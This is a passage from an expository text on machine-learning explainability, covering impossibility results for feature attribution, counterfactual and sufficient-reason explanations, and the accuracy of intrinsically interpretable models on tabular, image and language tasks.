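A Shapley value is still a true statement about the model. Here, −0.175 is exactly the average change due to the missed payments over both orders. It becomes unsound if the bank presents it as the effect of removing the missed payments while the income stays low, because that would raise the score by 0.22. Shapley values are therefore harder to interpret than the list of scores suggests, and readers who want to know what to change need a different number.

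### One formula for every case

Zhang and colleagues prove a general limit on *removal-based* explanations, which remove features from an input and record how the output changes. LIME and SHAP both work this way. The theorem concerns three requirements:

- The explanation is interpretable, meaning that it belongs to some chosen family of readable functions, such as sums of separate effects.
- It is efficient, meaning that it gives the model's exact output for the input it explains.
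- It is consistent, meaning that the same function serves as the explanation for every input, including versions of the original with features removed.

No method can satisfy all three properties for a model outside the readable family. A consistent method uses one readable function g for every input. If the method is also efficient on every input, g equals the model everywhere, so the model would have to belong to the readable family.

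In Zhang and colleagues' example, an AI system recommends four units of insulin for a patient with three positive test signals, and gives the signals weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor asks what the system would recommend without the third signal. Subtracting that signal's weight gives two units, but the system recommends three and now gives the remaining signals weights of 1.5 each. In both explanations the weights sum to the recommended dose, but the first set is a poor guide to the dose without the third signal.

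The proof resembles that of Rao's complexity gap theorem, but uses a family of functions instead of program length. Like Rao's, it gives no minimum size for the error. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove a second result for explanations that use several readable formulas, each covering some of the inputs. The formulas' total error plus their total distance from their average is at least the error of the best single formula. For the "both" model, the best additive formula is −¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂, which is off by ¼ on all four inputs. Using several additive formulas can reduce this error only if they differ from one another.

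A local explanation only has to apply to one person's case, so consistency is a demanding requirement for it. But people naturally use a list of weights to answer questions like the doctor's, and the adding-up property doesn't guarantee that the answers will be right.

### The choice of baseline

Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that no attribution method can have these four properties:

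- Specificity: a feature that never affects the output scores zero.
- Additivity: the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.
- Completeness, in the sense of adding up.
- Baseline invariance: if two baselines have the same output, they lead to the same ranking of the features.

The proof uses a theorem from research on cost sharing. The theorem implies that any method with the first three properties is a weighted average of *path methods*. A path method follows a route from the baseline to the input and credits each feature with the changes in the model's output due to that feature's own movement. Integrated gradients is the path method that follows a straight line.

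For a linear model, every route from the baseline to the input gives the same scores, so one linear example is enough to show the effect of changing the baseline. Jia and colleagues use f(x) = x₁ − x₂ with the input (1,0), where the output is 1. The baselines (−1,−1) and (1,1) both have an output of 0. From (−1,−1), x₁ rises by 2 and x₂ rises by 1, so the scores are 2 and −1. From (1,1), x₁ stays the same and x₂ falls by 1, so the scores are 0 and 1, and the ranking of the two features is reversed.

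The example breaks the paper's condition that outputs lie between 0 and 1. Passing x₁ − x₂ through a smooth S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1 fixes this. x₁ still ranks first from one baseline and x₂ from the other, as long as each feature moves in only one direction along the route.

Both lists can be right despite the reversal, because they compare the applicant with different baselines. Suppose x₁ is income and x₂ is debt. Compared with someone who has a low income and little debt, the applicant is helped by a higher income and hurt by more debt. Compared with someone who has the same high income and more debt, the applicant is helped only by owing less. A sound explanation therefore has to state its baseline. A bank that reports "income was your most important factor" without the comparison gives a shorter but ambiguous explanation.

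### No better than guessing

People use attributions to infer how a model behaves near an input, for instance whether raising a feature would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that any attribution method that is linear and complete (its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline) can fail to improve on random guessing at this task. The theorem covers both SHAP and integrated gradients.

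Suppose a borrower with the baseline income of 30,000 scores 0.40, and an applicant who earns 50,000 but is otherwise identical scores 0.60. Under model A, the score rises steadily with income, including above 50,000. Under model B, it climbs to 0.70 at 40,000, then falls to 0.60 at 50,000 and keeps falling. Income gets an attribution score of +0.20 under both models, but a pay rise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B.

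Any rule for interpreting the +0.20 must treat the two models alike. If someone following the rule answers "a pay rise would help" with probability p, they are right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the person ignored the attribution and tossed a coin.

The general proof extends this construction. In a model that is a sum of one curve per feature, completeness and linearity force each feature's score to equal its curve's height at the input minus the curve's average height over the baseline inputs. For any two behaviours near the input, one can bend the curves elsewhere until the two models have the same scores. The proof assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include the bent curves, which is easily true of neural networks, and that the baseline includes inputs outside the region the user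 is asking about.

The theorem describes a worst case and doesn't show that models trained on loan records often bend like model B. If their outputs mostly rise with income, a positive score would usually be a good guide to the effect of a pay rise. But we would have to know this about the models, because the guaranteed properties don't ensure it. The plain gradient, which lacks the adding-up property, would distinguish A from B in this example because it measures the slope at the applicant's own income.

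### Scores that jump

Readers might also hope that similar applicants will get similar explanations. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, prove that this is impossible wherever the model's output jumps, provided that the explanation tracks the model. They call an explanation E *locally faithful* if, for some constant c above zero and all inputs x′ near x,

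$$\operatorname{dist}\bigl(E(x),E(x')\bigr) \;\ge\; c\,\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert$$

If inputs arbitrarily close to x have outputs that differ from f(x) by at least a fixed amount η, their explanations must differ from E(x) by at least cη, so E is also discontinuous at x.

Attributions with the adding-up property and a fixed baseline always meet this condition. If the loan score jumps from 0.58 to 0.62 when income reaches 30,000, the attribution totals for two applicants on either side of that threshold must differ by 0.04, so at least one feature's attribution must jump.

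The unstable scores are accurate here, because the bank does treat the two applicants differently. Smoothing the scores would make them easier to apply to similar people but would hide the threshold. Sengupta and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but gives the reader no information. Their theorem does not apply to models whose outputs change smoothly.

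Scores can also change when the bank retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can at once reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining, and order every pair of features. Retraining can produce equally good models that rank two such features in opposite orders, so a fixed ranking cannot match both.

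Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender's model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 retrainings with different random seeds, SHAP can rank each of them as the main factor about half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models made reversals rare, but meant reporting interchangeable features as tied. However, an average over many models explains what the training process tends to produce, and an applicant refused by one of those models may still need to know what that model did.

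### Longer explanations or narrower questions

One reply is to add terms for interactions between features. The "both" model equals x₁x₂, and the "exactly one" model equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, so a single extra term distinguishes each from its counterpart in the table. The number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features have 20 separate effects, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Allowing every group guarantees an exact formula for any model with on/off features, but with twenty features that formula can have over a million terms.

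Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing which terms a reader can handle and requiring the explanation to be right about those. They call an explanation *truthful* if it captures everything in the model that the chosen terms can express and leaves out the rest. If only separate effects are allowed, the formula −¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ is truthful about the "both" model, even though it gets every output wrong by ¼. Each weight correctly gives the average effect of switching on that feature, which is to raise the model's output by ½ when the other feature is equally likely to be on or off. The explanation is sound if the bank describes the weights as averages, but not if it presents the formula as a way to calculate outputs.

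The Harmonica method fits a formula with interaction terms to randomly chosen versions of an input. On photographs divided into 16 patches, a variant with nine formulas had an error 31.8 times lower than that of integrated gradients when at most one patch was missing. But a formula that includes interactions between pairs of patches can have 137 terms, including a constant, compared with 16 scores in an ordinary attribution.

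Adding terms to an explanation does not always make it more truthful. On film reviews, Zhang and colleagues measured errors in the part of the model that terms with up to three features can express. SHAP's error was 1.39. Harmonica reduced this to 0.54 with pairs of features and 0.17 with groups of three, but Faith-SHAP, which also uses pairs, had an error of 15.5.

Jia and colleagues prefer to restrict what the model can use. They retrained a model that predicts pancreatic cancer after cutting its inputs from 5,427 features to 83. Its score for ranking patients by risk fell only from 0.834 to 0.826, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is then exactly true that the model uses only these 83 features, but this doesn't tell a doctor how any of them affected a patient's result.

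Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from a precise question and answering it by running the model repeatedly, which they found can outperform many complex attribution methods. The bank can find out whether a pay rise of 5,000 would help the applicant who earns 50,000 by changing the income and running the model again. A single run distinguishes model A from model B, which no complete and linear attribution could do.

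If the bank wants to know how often the same pay rise would help applicants like this one, it needs more runs. About 9,600 randomly chosen cases are enough to estimate the share of applicants it would help to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Each case needs two runs, one with the pay rise and one without. The result is a single number that an applicant can read, with a known margin of error, but it covers only this change and this group of applicants.

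## Can a short explanation be exactly true?

Rerunning a bank's model with a different income for an applicant shows exactly how that change affects the output, and the result can be stated in one line. Yet Rudin argues that every explanation of a black box must be wrong, since a completely faithful one would equal the model. Rudin adds that a copy that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs is wrong about the other 10%. A reader who can't tell which inputs it gets wrong has little reason to trust it on the rest.

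The argument assumes that an explanation is, in Rudin's words, "a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the behavior" of the black box. This is the most common sense of the word in machine learning. The conclusion holds for copies of the whole function, and Rao's complexity gap theorem proves it for every copy simpler than the model. But many explanations only make a claim about some of the model's inputs, and such a claim can be short and exactly true however complicated the model is.

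### What would have changed the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose a bank requires a score of 0.6 for a loan, and an applicant who earns 25,000 scores 0.58 but would score 0.62 with an income of 30,000. The bank can tell this applicant, "With 5,000 more in income, you would have got the loan," and can confirm it by running the model once with each income.

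Since the sentence covers only two inputs, the applicant can't infer that a rise of 10,000 would also be enough, or that 5,000 would be enough for a neighbour with more debt. Even to claim that no smaller rise would be enough, the bank would have to test every income between 25,000 and 30,000 at which one of the trees has a threshold. If it wanted the smallest change across six features, with ten thresholds on each, it would have to consider 11⁶ combinations, or about 1.8 million.

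Rudin objects that counterfactuals can be true without being useful. A refused applicant might have qualified by cutting debt by $5,000 and raising savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Both counterfactuals are true, but the applicant needs the one that is easier to act on, and the bank doesn't know which one that is. Rudin points out that this information is hard to collect and can change while the applicant is trying to follow the advice. The bank could list every counterfactual and let the applicant choose, but the list might be too long to read.

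### What was enough to settle the decision

A *sufficient reason* is a set of features that settles the output whatever values the other features take. Let f be the model's yes/no decision, x the applicant and S a set of features. S is a sufficient reason for f(x) if every input z that agrees with x on S gets the same output:

$$z_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(x)$$

Researchers also call this an *abductive explanation*, or a *prime implicant* if every feature in it is necessary for the guarantee. The complete list of features is always sufficient, so the question is how short a reason can be. A reason is *minimal* if dropping any one of its features removes the guarantee, and *minimum* if no other reason is shorter. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which x₂ and x₃ together form a minimal reason for a prediction, although x₁ alone is also enough.

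Rudin's own paper includes an example of a short sufficient reason for a long model's decision. A lender's model refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as having a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent accounts. The whole model might fill several pages, but a refused client needs to see only one condition that applies. That explanation is exactly true because the condition is enough for a refusal regardless of the rest of the client's credit history. Rudin presents this as a merit of one type of model, not as a way to explain black boxes.

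Approvals by the same model are harder to explain. An approved client has met none of the conditions for refusal, so a sufficient reason has to include, for each condition, at least one fact that rules it out. Rudin avoids the problem by assuming the lender has to justify only refusals.

Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every counterfactual. If a reason left out all the features that a counterfactual changes, the change couldn't affect the output, and the counterfactual would be false. The applicant who scored 0.41 would have scored 0.63 without the missed payments, so every sufficient reason for that refusal includes the missed payments.

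### Trading certainty for length

Suppose a model takes five bits and outputs 1 if at least three of them are 1. For the input 11111, any three bits form a sufficient reason, because three ones guarantee an output of 1. A shorter list doesn't guarantee the output, but it can make it likely. If the other bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability that the model outputs 1 is 7/8 when two bits are fixed at 1, and 11/16 when only one is.

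| Bits fixed at 1 | Chance that the output is 1 | Inputs that match (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 |
| 1 | 68.75% | 16 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 8 |
| 3 | 100% | 4 |

With two bits fixed, for instance, the other three have eight possible combinations, and only 000 fails to produce a majority, which gives 7/8. As the table shows, each extra bit makes the reason more certain but also longer. It also halves the number of inputs the reason covers.

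Accepting a small chance of error can shorten a reason much more when the input has more bits. For a majority vote of 101 bits, an exact reason needs 51 of them, while 16 are enough to make the output at least 95% certain. One sentence can describe this whole model, but the input in which every bit is 1 has about 2 × 10²⁹ different exact reasons, too many for anyone to read.

A set of features that keeps the output the same with probability of at least δ is a *probabilistic* sufficient reason:

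$$\Pr\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr) \ge \delta$$

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) recommends this version because exact reasons are often too long for people to take in. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* illustrates it with a hypothetical loan approval. Six conditions might be needed to guarantee approval, including five years with the same account and two years in employment. With only two conditions, on income and debt-to-income ratio, 98% of the applicants who meet them might be approved.

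A probabilistic reason can also be exactly true. "98% of the applicants who meet these two conditions get the loan" is a correct statement about the model, even though the conditions don't guarantee approval. Unlike Rudin's copy with 90% agreement, this statement includes its own error rate, but it doesn't identify the 2% who don't get the loan.

The percentage depends on which applicants the bank counts. A 98% reason might hold for every applicant in one city and for only 80% in another. An exact reason has no exceptions, so it holds for any mixture of applicants, but it may need extra conditions just to rule out exceptions that never occur in practice.

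Adding a true condition to a probabilistic reason can make it less certain, so a longer explanation is not always better. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two bits is 1. It outputs 1 for three of the four possible inputs. To explain its output for the input 01, fixing only the first bit at 0 lowers this proportion to one in two, while fixing only the second bit at 1 guarantees an output of 1.

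The same idea gives a way to measure the size of an attribution. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) rank the features by the size of their scores. They define the *effective complexity* as the number of top-ranked features that must be fixed to keep the expected error below a chosen tolerance. For the majority function on five bits, at the input 11111, the effective complexity is two if the reader tolerates errors in 15% of cases and three if the reader tolerates none.

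### Finding a sufficient reason

The standard method starts with all the features and tries dropping them one at a time, putting a feature back if the remaining ones no longer guarantee the output. The result is always minimal, meaning that no feature can be removed from it, but it may not be the smallest possible, since it depends on the order in which the features are tried. Testing each feature separately and dropping all the unnecessary ones together doesn't work. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least one of two bits is 1. If both bits are 1, either can be dropped on its own, but dropping both leaves nothing to guarantee the output.

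For 40 features this takes only 40 checks, but each check has to cover every combination of the dropped features' values. For neural networks, the check is NP-complete, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Finding a minimum reason is harder still. According to results collected in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, finding the shortest probabilistic reason for a prediction is NP-hard even for a single decision tree.

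*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation by merging neurons that behave alike. For each output, the smaller network gives a range that always contains the original network's value. If the lowest score in one class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range, the original network must choose that class. A reason found with the smaller network therefore also holds for the original, which an ordinary surrogate doesn't guarantee.

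Merging neurons can make a reason longer, though. In the paper's small example, fixing the third of three features is enough to determine the original network's prediction. In the merged network, the two classes' output ranges then overlap (17 to 59 and 4 to 28), so the method cannot confirm that the third feature is enough. It can confirm the second and third together, which give separate ranges of 31 to 59 and 12 to 28. Splitting some of the merged neurons again narrows the ranges until the method can confirm the third feature alone.

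### How long are sufficient reasons for trained models?

Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured how much reasons shrink when the guarantee drops below 100% in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*. They used three types of fairly simple model: decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers (which add up separate evidence from each feature) and decision diagrams (trees whose branches can rejoin). The figures below are the average number of features per reason for some of their datasets.

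| Model | Data | 100% certain | At least 95% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Spam emails | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Decision tree | Census incomes | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Decision tree | Printed letters | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Naive Bayes | Mushrooms | 10.7 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Naive Bayes | Census incomes | 6.8 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Decision diagram | Lending | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.2 |

Accepting 95% certainty halves the length of the reasons for the spam and mushroom models but hardly shortens those for the lending model. Small reductions are more typical of the trees and diagrams, where dropping to 95% shortened the reasons by less than a fifth on 12 of the 13 datasets that Izza and colleagues used. For the naive Bayes models in the table, Izza and colleagues shortened only exact reasons of more than seven features.

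The lending model has nine features, and an exact reason for one of its decisions includes eight of them on average. Such a reason is exactly true but hardly shorter than the full list of features, and an applicant would learn from it that almost everything on the form was needed to settle the decision.

Izza and colleagues treated every combination of feature values as equally likely, including combinations that no email or applicant has. The percentages may therefore be quite different for real inputs, but the exact reasons don't depend on this assumption.

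They also tested Anchor, a popular method that looks for short rules by sampling a model's outputs and aims for 95% certainty. Even when they drew the samples uniformly, to match how they measured certainty, Anchor's rules averaged at least 95% on only one of seven decision-tree datasets, and averaged 32% on another. A rule that comes with a percentage is sound only if the percentage is correct, and Anchor's percentages were often wrong.

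Exact reasons for neural networks are much longer. Boumazouza and colleagues calculated them for networks that recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. For a network with only two hidden layers of ten neurons each, the average reason contained 224 pixels. For a small convolutional network, which looks for patterns in patches of the image, the average was 114 pixels. These averages leave out images for which no pixels had to be fixed.

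The guarantees are also weak, since they hold only if each of the other pixels changes by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If those pixels could take any value, the shortest reason would be at least as long and probably longer. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports similar sizes for other networks, averaging 204 pixels for digits after 100 seconds of computing and 308 for small colour photographs after 1,000 seconds. More computing time could have shortened some of these reasons.

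Someone can look at 224 highlighted pixels in a second, so the number overstates the effort of seeing them. But the image doesn't explain why those pixels determine the output, and understanding that is at least as hard as the number implies.

### Which training examples produced the output

A different kind of exact explanation lists the training examples that determined an output. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) makes this possible by replacing the last step of a neural language model. The network still turns each text into a list of numbers, but a simpler method uses these numbers to choose a label. One such method finds the five training texts whose numbers are closest to those of the new text and takes a majority vote of their labels. Those five texts and their labels give an exact account of the vote.

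Su and colleagues tested the method with three language models on two tasks, detecting toxic language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing the last step with the five-text vote changed accuracy by less than 1% in every case. But the explanation is exact only for the new system, and the original network may give a different answer to the same text. The explanation also doesn't cover how the network computed the numbers, so a reader can see which five texts were used in the vote but not why the network placed them closest.

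Other wrappers need far more examples to explain an output fully. A decision tree takes a vote among all the training texts that reach the same end point, and in these experiments at least 20 texts reached each one. A third method, L-means, sorts the training texts into as many clusters as there are labels and gives a new text the label of the nearest cluster. Every text in a cluster helps determine its centre, so a full explanation of one output can include thousands of texts.

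Su and colleagues describe two ways to shorten such an account. The system can use fewer examples, which may make it less accurate, or it can use them all and show only some, which makes the explanation less complete. If five neighbours vote three to two that a text is toxic, but two of the nearest three voted that it is harmless, showing only those three would contradict the result. Su and colleagues suggest that it may be more intuitive to show the nearest examples that form a majority for the result. Every example shown would have taken part in the vote, but the reader wouldn't learn how close the vote was.

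Changing the question slightly can also turn a short answer into a long one. To find out how firmly the training data supported an output, Su and colleagues removed training examples until the output changed. With the five-text vote, they removed a median of 211 for toxic language and about 78 for the sentence task. With L-means, the medians were 6,377 and 140,523. They don't claim that these are the smallest sets that would change the output.

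### True statements that mislead

Rudin's claim is correct about short copies of complex models, but it doesn't apply to explanations in general. A counterfactual, a sufficient reason or a list of five voting texts can be short and exactly true. No method can provide a short, true and complete account of a model that has no short equivalent. Anyone who wants to know how the whole model behaves therefore still faces the trade-off, while someone with a narrow question may be able to avoid it. Even a narrow question doesn't always have a short answer, because exact reasons can be long, as they were for the lending model and the digit networks.

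A short statement can be true and still be a poor explanation, because what it leaves out can mislead. Rudin gives the example of maps that highlight the parts of a photograph a network relied on. For a picture of a husky, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Even if both maps correctly show which parts the network used, neither shows how it used them.

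A sufficient reason is similarly incomplete because it lists the features that settle an output but not how strongly, or in which direction, each one acts. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* gives the example of a borrower who pays 8% interest. A sufficient reason would list only the borrower's debt ratio and credit history. Weights would also show that the low debt ratio lowered the rate by 3 percentage points and the short credit history raised it by 11.

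The most troubling omissions are deliberate. Suppose a bank refuses a loan when at least three of five facts count against the applicant: missed payments, low income, high debt, a short employment history and foreign nationality. If all five count against an applicant, the bank can truthfully say that the missed payments, low income and high debt were enough to refuse the loan, and not mention nationality. If the applicant asks whether a citizen with the same record would have got the loan, the bank can truthfully answer no, because four facts would still count against that person.

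Yet the model does use nationality. The other four facts have 16 possible combinations, and in six of them exactly two of the facts count against the applicant, so nationality decides the outcome. Neither of the bank's answers would show this. To find out, the applicant would have to ask about people whose records differ from their own, which requires a more complete explanation than one about a single decision.

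## Does using a readable model from the start avoid the trade-off?

The bank could replace its 500 trees with a points table. Each applicant might start with 50 points, lose 12 for each missed payment and 8 for high debt, gain 10 for an income above 30,000, and need 40 to get the loan. A refused applicant could redo the sum and see exactly what would have changed the result. The table is a sound and complete explanation because it is the model. There is no separate function g that could differ from f, even on rare inputs, and no risk of attributing an effect of income to postcode.

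Researchers call such models *intrinsically interpretable*. They include linear formulas with few weights, short lists of rules, shallow decision trees and *additive models*, which add up one curve per feature. Each is a sound account of how it produces its own outputs, though not necessarily of why people default. The drawback, if there is one, is lower accuracy, because the bank has fewer functions to choose from.

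### Why a simple model may be accurate enough

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accurate models generally have to be complex, and called this the Occam dilemma. In the same paper, he described the *Rashomon effect*: many different models often fit the same data about equally well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that the Rashomon effect undermines the Occam dilemma, because if there are many good models, some of them are likely to be readable.

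The *Rashomon set* contains every model in a family F whose error L is within some tolerance ε of the error of the best one, f*:

$$\{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

The argument has three steps.

1. The set is large enough to contain a whole "ball" of models, meaning a good model together with every model within a distance δ of it.
2. Simple functions can approximate complicated ones, so every complicated model has a simple one within δ of it.
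3. The simple model closest to the centre of the ball is therefore inside the ball, and so it is nearly as accurate as the best model.

If the set contains several balls that don't overlap, it contains at least that many simple models.

The first step is most plausible when outcomes are noisy. Suppose an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying. Predicting repayment would be right 55% of the time and predicting default 45% of the time, so switching the prediction lowers expected accuracy for such applicants by 10 percentage points. A small tree could give different predictions from the bank's model for 20% of applicants, all of them this uncertain, and be only 2 percentage points less accurate overall. If the outcomes were certain and the bank's model predicted them correctly, the same differences would lower accuracy by 20 points.

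According to Rudin, noise also favours simple models because it makes complicated ones generalise worse to new data. Their users then have to move to simpler families, where a larger share of the models perform about equally well.

The second step is harder to establish. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), which develops the theory, acknowledges that it is generally difficult to prove whether a given Rashomon set contains an interpretable model. A simpler model also isn't necessarily readable. In Rudin's illustration, the functions close to a polynomial may include polynomials of a lower degree, but a polynomial of degree 40 is no easier to read than one of degree 50. The theory explains why accurate, readable models might be common, but the only way to show that one exists for the bank's data is to train it.

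Even if an accurate, readable model exists, the usual training methods may miss it. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin objects that the B applies to CART, Breiman's 1984 method, which chooses one question at a time and never optimises the tree as a whole. Newer methods can find accurate small trees within minutes, even for large datasets. Rudin also counts more models as simple than Breiman apparently did, including any additive model or optimised tree that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper.

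Rudin worked with noisy data when predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a standard linear method for yes/no outcomes. Because the model was readable, the power company's engineers could also comment on how it worked, which helped Rudin's team find faults in the data and made the final predictions more accurate.

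### What readable models cost on tables of data

Most comparisons use tabular data, such as loan records, in which each column has a meaning. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

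Even without a strict trade-off, there can be a small one. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) used credit and bankruptcy data to compare readable models with XGBoost, a popular program that builds models from many trees, like the bank's. It scored each model on how well it ranked people by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best additive model typically scored 0.011 less than XGBoost. A logistic formula that could not use negative weights scored 0.340 less, so a readable model can be almost as good as XGBoost or nearly useless.

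The type of readable model also matters when the task is to predict a quantity, such as a price. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Explainable boosting machines (a type of additive model) and symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula) predicted quantities best, while linear formulas were among the worst. For yes/no outcomes, most of the methods performed similarly. One possible reason is that a yes/no answer changes only when the score crosses a threshold, so moderate errors in the score often don't change it.

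*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) found the same contrast when comparing additive models with XGBoost. XGBoost was more accurate on 12 of the 14 datasets where the model predicts a quantity, but on only 5 of the 10 where it predicts a yes/no outcome. The paper also tests a way to narrow the gap, which is to give some features more than one curve. In a model of bike rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, it adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A reader can still look up the effect of the hour on one plot.

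Allowing more conditions for choosing a curve increased the models' median accuracy but also their median length across the 12 datasets on which XGBoost beat the ordinary additive model.

| Conditions per curve (at most) | Interactions to read | Share of the gap to XGBoost closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 37% |
| 3 | 9.6 | 49% |

This frontier resembles the one for surrogates, but it trades length against accuracy instead of fidelity. All three versions are perfectly sound, so a reader who chooses a shorter model gets worse predictions but an equally truthful explanation.

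*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard, rates models on 51 datasets using the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a web page that reproduces the ratings, puts the explainable boosting machine about 160 points behind LightGBM, another program that builds models from many trees. That gap corresponds to LightGBM winning on roughly 72% of datasets. However, Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins, not by how much, so many tiny losses would produce the same gap as many large ones.

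Since 2025, the strongest competitors on small tables have included foundation models, large networks that predict new records from labelled examples without retraining. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) uses one of these networks to build a linear formula for each case. The method fits one formula to the network's predictions for the whole dataset, finds the past cases that the network represents most similarly to the new one, and fits a correction to those cases. The combined formula makes the prediction. In 386 tests, its accuracy was on average 1.1 percentage points below that of the foundation model TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost, a third tree-based program, in 266 of them.

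A formula like this is sound in a way that LIME's isn't, because the system calculates its scores from the weights that the applicant sees. But the formula changes from one applicant to the next, and Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the weights do not show how the features affected the choice of similar cases. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes another system in which only the last step is readable. Each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, and the system performs about as well as other foundation models on 55 datasets. Both systems lose little accuracy, partly because a large network still determines which past cases count.

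### Images

The argument that readable models sacrifice accuracy is stronger for photographs. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) argues that some tasks depend on patterns too complex for a simple model to learn. Almost everyone can recognise a chair, but decades of attempts to define useful features in terms of pixels produced much worse results than networks that learn their own features. The same was true of language. Rudin partly agrees, noting that a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so the label has no noise, and the Rashomon effect may be weaker for such problems.

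In 2021, Jae Myung Kim, Junsuk Choe, Zeynep Akata and Seong Joon Oh introduced CALM (class activation latent mapping), an attempt to build an explanation into an image classifier. It changes only the last step, so the early layers remain unreadable. For each class and each position in the picture, the network calculates the probability that both the picture belongs to the class and the evidence for it is at that position. Adding these probabilities over all positions gives the probability of the class. The map of where the evidence lies is therefore part of the calculation rather than an approximation made afterwards.

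Such constraints do not always reduce accuracy. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), image networks that classify a picture by comparing it with stored examples have matched the accuracy of unconstrained ones. In these networks, too, only the later steps are readable, since a reader can see which example the network matched to the picture but not everything that led it to match them.

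A readable model can also leave the hard cases to a black box. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) train decision trees that do this. The tree determines which inputs to pass on, so anyone can see which answers it explains. For photographs of 200 bird species, one network first recognises features that people can name, and a tree then uses them to identify the species. With a tree at most eight questions deep, the system was as accurate as one that used a 60,000-parameter network for this second step, and the tree answered 57% of cases itself.

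For that 57%, the explanations show exactly how the system gets from the named features to its answer, but the other 43% have no explanation. The system keeps its accuracy and the soundness of its explanations by giving up completeness. The tree can't be much smaller and still name all 200 bird species, because each species needs at least one end point, and a tree seven questions deep has at most 128.

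### Language models with few connections

No existing points table can write an essay. Suzuki and Wang's four conditions imply that a model short enough to read must perform badly when the right outputs have no short description. Researchers have therefore tried to make parts of a language model readable instead of the whole.

To make small language models readable from the start, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained them on Python code with nearly all of their weights held at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A weight is the strength of a connection between two units. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was not zero. Each unit then had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over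 many units.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, or group of connected units, that could do the task. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average activity and required the circuit to give the right answer a probability of roughly 86% on average. At this and other levels of performance, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

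One circuit uses 12 units and nine connections to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model copies the second unit's value from the position where the first unit responded, and that value determines the closing mark.

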